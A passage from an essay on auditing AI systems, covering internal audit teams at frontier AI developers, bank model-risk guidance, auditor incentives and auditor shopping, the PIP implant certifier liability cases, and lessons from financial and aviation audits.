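A company can set up checks that are somewhat independent of its developers without hiring outsiders. An internal audit function is a team that checks how the company manages risk and reports to the board instead of the managers it examines. Banks and listed companies commonly have one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for developers of the most capable models.

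They recommend that auditors examine three things together: the model's behaviour, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and the decisions of the people in charge, because each can appear sound while another fails. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had a risk register and written policies for handling incidents, but it left a known software flaw unpatched, which hackers exploited.

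Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists when needed. The internal team could examine secrets the company won't show outsiders, while the specialists would add skills and credibility. Annual audits are standard in other industries, but they cite an estimate that major frontier models appear about every 110 days, so a company could release three between audits. They suggest adding rapid six-to-eight-week reviews after an incident or sudden change, although these give only limited assurance.

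This is a design proposal, with no test of whether such a team would prevent harm. Its members would still depend on the company for their salaries. An internal auditor who reports to the board is more independent than a product manager, but a board that wants to launch can ignore both.

Banks come closest to a working example. Under US guidance from 2011, known as SR 11-7, supervisors expected banks to have their models challenged by knowledgeable people who were independent of the developers and had enough influence to get the models changed. On 17 April 2026, three US agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

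The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026). It still covers other AI models (Patomak, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, 2026), including a bank's conventional credit-scoring model, but not a language model that summarises loan applications.

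The exclusion still leaves banks responsible for controlling how they use language models. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* (2026) quotes the next sentence of the guidance, which says that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its controls for anything not covered. The guidance is not a strict rule even for the models it covers. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, only for weak risk management linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law. The agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones. Bank supervisors have asked for independent checks on models for 15 years, but they have not yet decided how those checks should work for chatbots and agents.

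### Who pays, and who chooses

Most companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who fails too many clients may lose business. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

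The same reform might work for AI where a second auditor can repeat the measurement, such as the gap between groups in a saved set of applications. It would help less with judging whether a company's safety culture is healthy. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above. At lower levels, they rely on measures such as disclosing financial ties and making staff wait before moving between auditors and AI companies.

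Companies can also try several auditors and publish only a pass. Each of the 200 faulty hiring models described earlier has a 20% chance of passing any one audit. With three auditors, the chance of getting at least one pass rises to 49%, assuming the auditors' mistakes are independent. If every owner did this, about 98 faulty models would pass, along with nearly all the sound ones. The share of passing models that are faulty would rise from 5% to 11%, which removes most of the advantage over self-assessment. A public register of every audit a company starts, including those it abandons, would make this practice much harder.

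Shopping for an auditor is easiest when the client also controls what the auditor examines. A company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proposes its own scope, though the certifier must make sure that it includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. The client also tells the certifier beforehand what it can't show, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier thinks it can't do an adequate audit without that material, the audit can't take place until the client grants access. This rule is sensible, but it leaves the decision to the certifier, which earns nothing from the audit if it refuses to do it.

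Restricted access affects even well-regarded reviewers. According to Gomez and colleagues, when METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk, it relied mainly on the company's answers about its assumptions instead of inspecting the sensitive evidence. METR probably couldn't have got more by insisting, and a limited review is better than none, but an auditor should tell readers what it couldn't see. Financial auditors already have to qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, if a client withholds important evidence. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

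### What TÜV Rheinland owed PIP's patients

If an auditor misses a serious fault, the people harmed may also seek compensation from the auditor. The PIP breast implant scandal is the best precedent, because courts in two countries had to decide what a certifier owed to patients it had never dealt with.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone that no regulator had approved for medical use. EU law required an outside body to approve the manufacturer's quality system, and PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always with advance notice. It did not inspect the company's business records or order tests of the implants. By the time French inspectors found the industrial silicone in March 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP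 implants.

PIP went bankrupt, and a French court convicted its founder of fraud. PIP's insurance covered only women treated in France, up to a limit, so many patients sought compensation from the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. It replied that PIP had deceived it too, and that its job was to check the quality system, not the implants.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued the certifier TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records, but that they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations if they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court also held that certifiers' role was to protect patients, and left national law to determine when patients could claim compensation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim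 because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had ignored such evidence. In a separate case in 2020, it accepted that a certifier could in principle be liable to patients.

French courts were harsher on TÜV Rheinland. In 2018 France's highest civil court overturned a ruling in the certifier's favour, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent. One problem was that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the implants it sold, which TÜV Rheinland could have discovered by checking PIP's purchases.

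The certifier therefore owed the patients careful work within its role under the same EU directive, but not a guarantee that the implants were safe. The German and French courts disagreed about how suspicious it had to be to meet that duty. EU legislators later extended the role, and since 2021 certifiers of medical devices have had to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and test samples of the products.

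A rejected job applicant would probably have a weaker claim against the firm that issued an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate than PIP's implant patients had against its certifier. To protect patients, EU law required PIP to have a certificate before it could sell implants, whereas the AI certificate is voluntary and doesn't concern any particular model. The rules reproduced by NABCB require a certifier to have insurance or similar cover for injury, property damage and financial loss. But according to a note in the rules, "this is not product liability", and the cover is limited to damage from a client's failure to follow the management standard. PIP is a closer precedent for the outside bodies that will assess some biometric systems under the AI Act, because the Act gives them a role in protecting the public.

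PIP also shows what auditors miss when they look only at documents the client has prepared. For the ranking model, the equivalent of checking the gel purchases would be comparing the version the auditor tested with the one rejecting applicants today. A certifier who read only the firm's written release procedure would not notice if the two differed.

### Why audits work better in finance and aviation

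Defenders of outside audits can reply that financial audits have every fault described so far and are still worth having. Companies pay their own financial auditors, some of whom have missed very large frauds, including at Enron and Wirecard. In 2023 the US body that inspects auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), found that 46% of the audits it reviewed lacked sufficient evidence for the auditor's opinion. The accounts in those audits were not necessarily wrong, and the board tends to inspect riskier audits. Investors still prefer audited accounts, because an audit makes lying harder and more dangerous.

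Aviation has similar conflicts of interest. In the United States, employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX was certified this way, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Investigators found that software relying on a single sensor was central to both, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft until Boeing changed the design. Flying remains very safe, partly because the industry learns from failures like this one.

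This is a good argument against rejecting AI audits just because auditors are imperfect, but a weaker one for trusting AI audits as much as financial audits, because both industries have advantages AI doesn't yet have.

Financial auditors work from settled standards. Accounting rules specify when a company may count a sale as revenue, so two auditors with the same records should usually agree. There is no such standard for whether the ranking model is fair, so two auditors can agree on every number and still disagree about its fairness.

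Incident data may matter even more. Plane crashes are hard to hide and investigators publish their causes, but an applicant whom a model wrongly holds back usually doesn't know it, so the auditor doesn't learn that it passed a faulty model. Without such feedback, auditors can't tell which of their checks predict harm.

An aircraft also keeps its approved design until the manufacturer gets a change approved, whereas the software firm might update its model every month. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. This is reasonable, but somebody would have to monitor those assumptions.

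The United States created the PCAOB in 2002, after Enron collapsed, to audit financial auditors, and the board can fine or ban firms that do poor work. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI. Singapore's yearly renewal of testers' accreditation is a modest step toward this, though the foundation's published criteria don't mention rechecking a sample of a tester's past work.

Companies don't need to wait for perfect conditions before having their AI systems audited. Financial auditors worked long before their standards were settled, and their disputes helped produce those standards. AI auditors could begin with claims they can clearly confirm or refute. For example, they can recalculate the 4-point gap from the original records, check that the tested model is the one in use, and find out whether recruiters reread rejected applications as they are supposed to.
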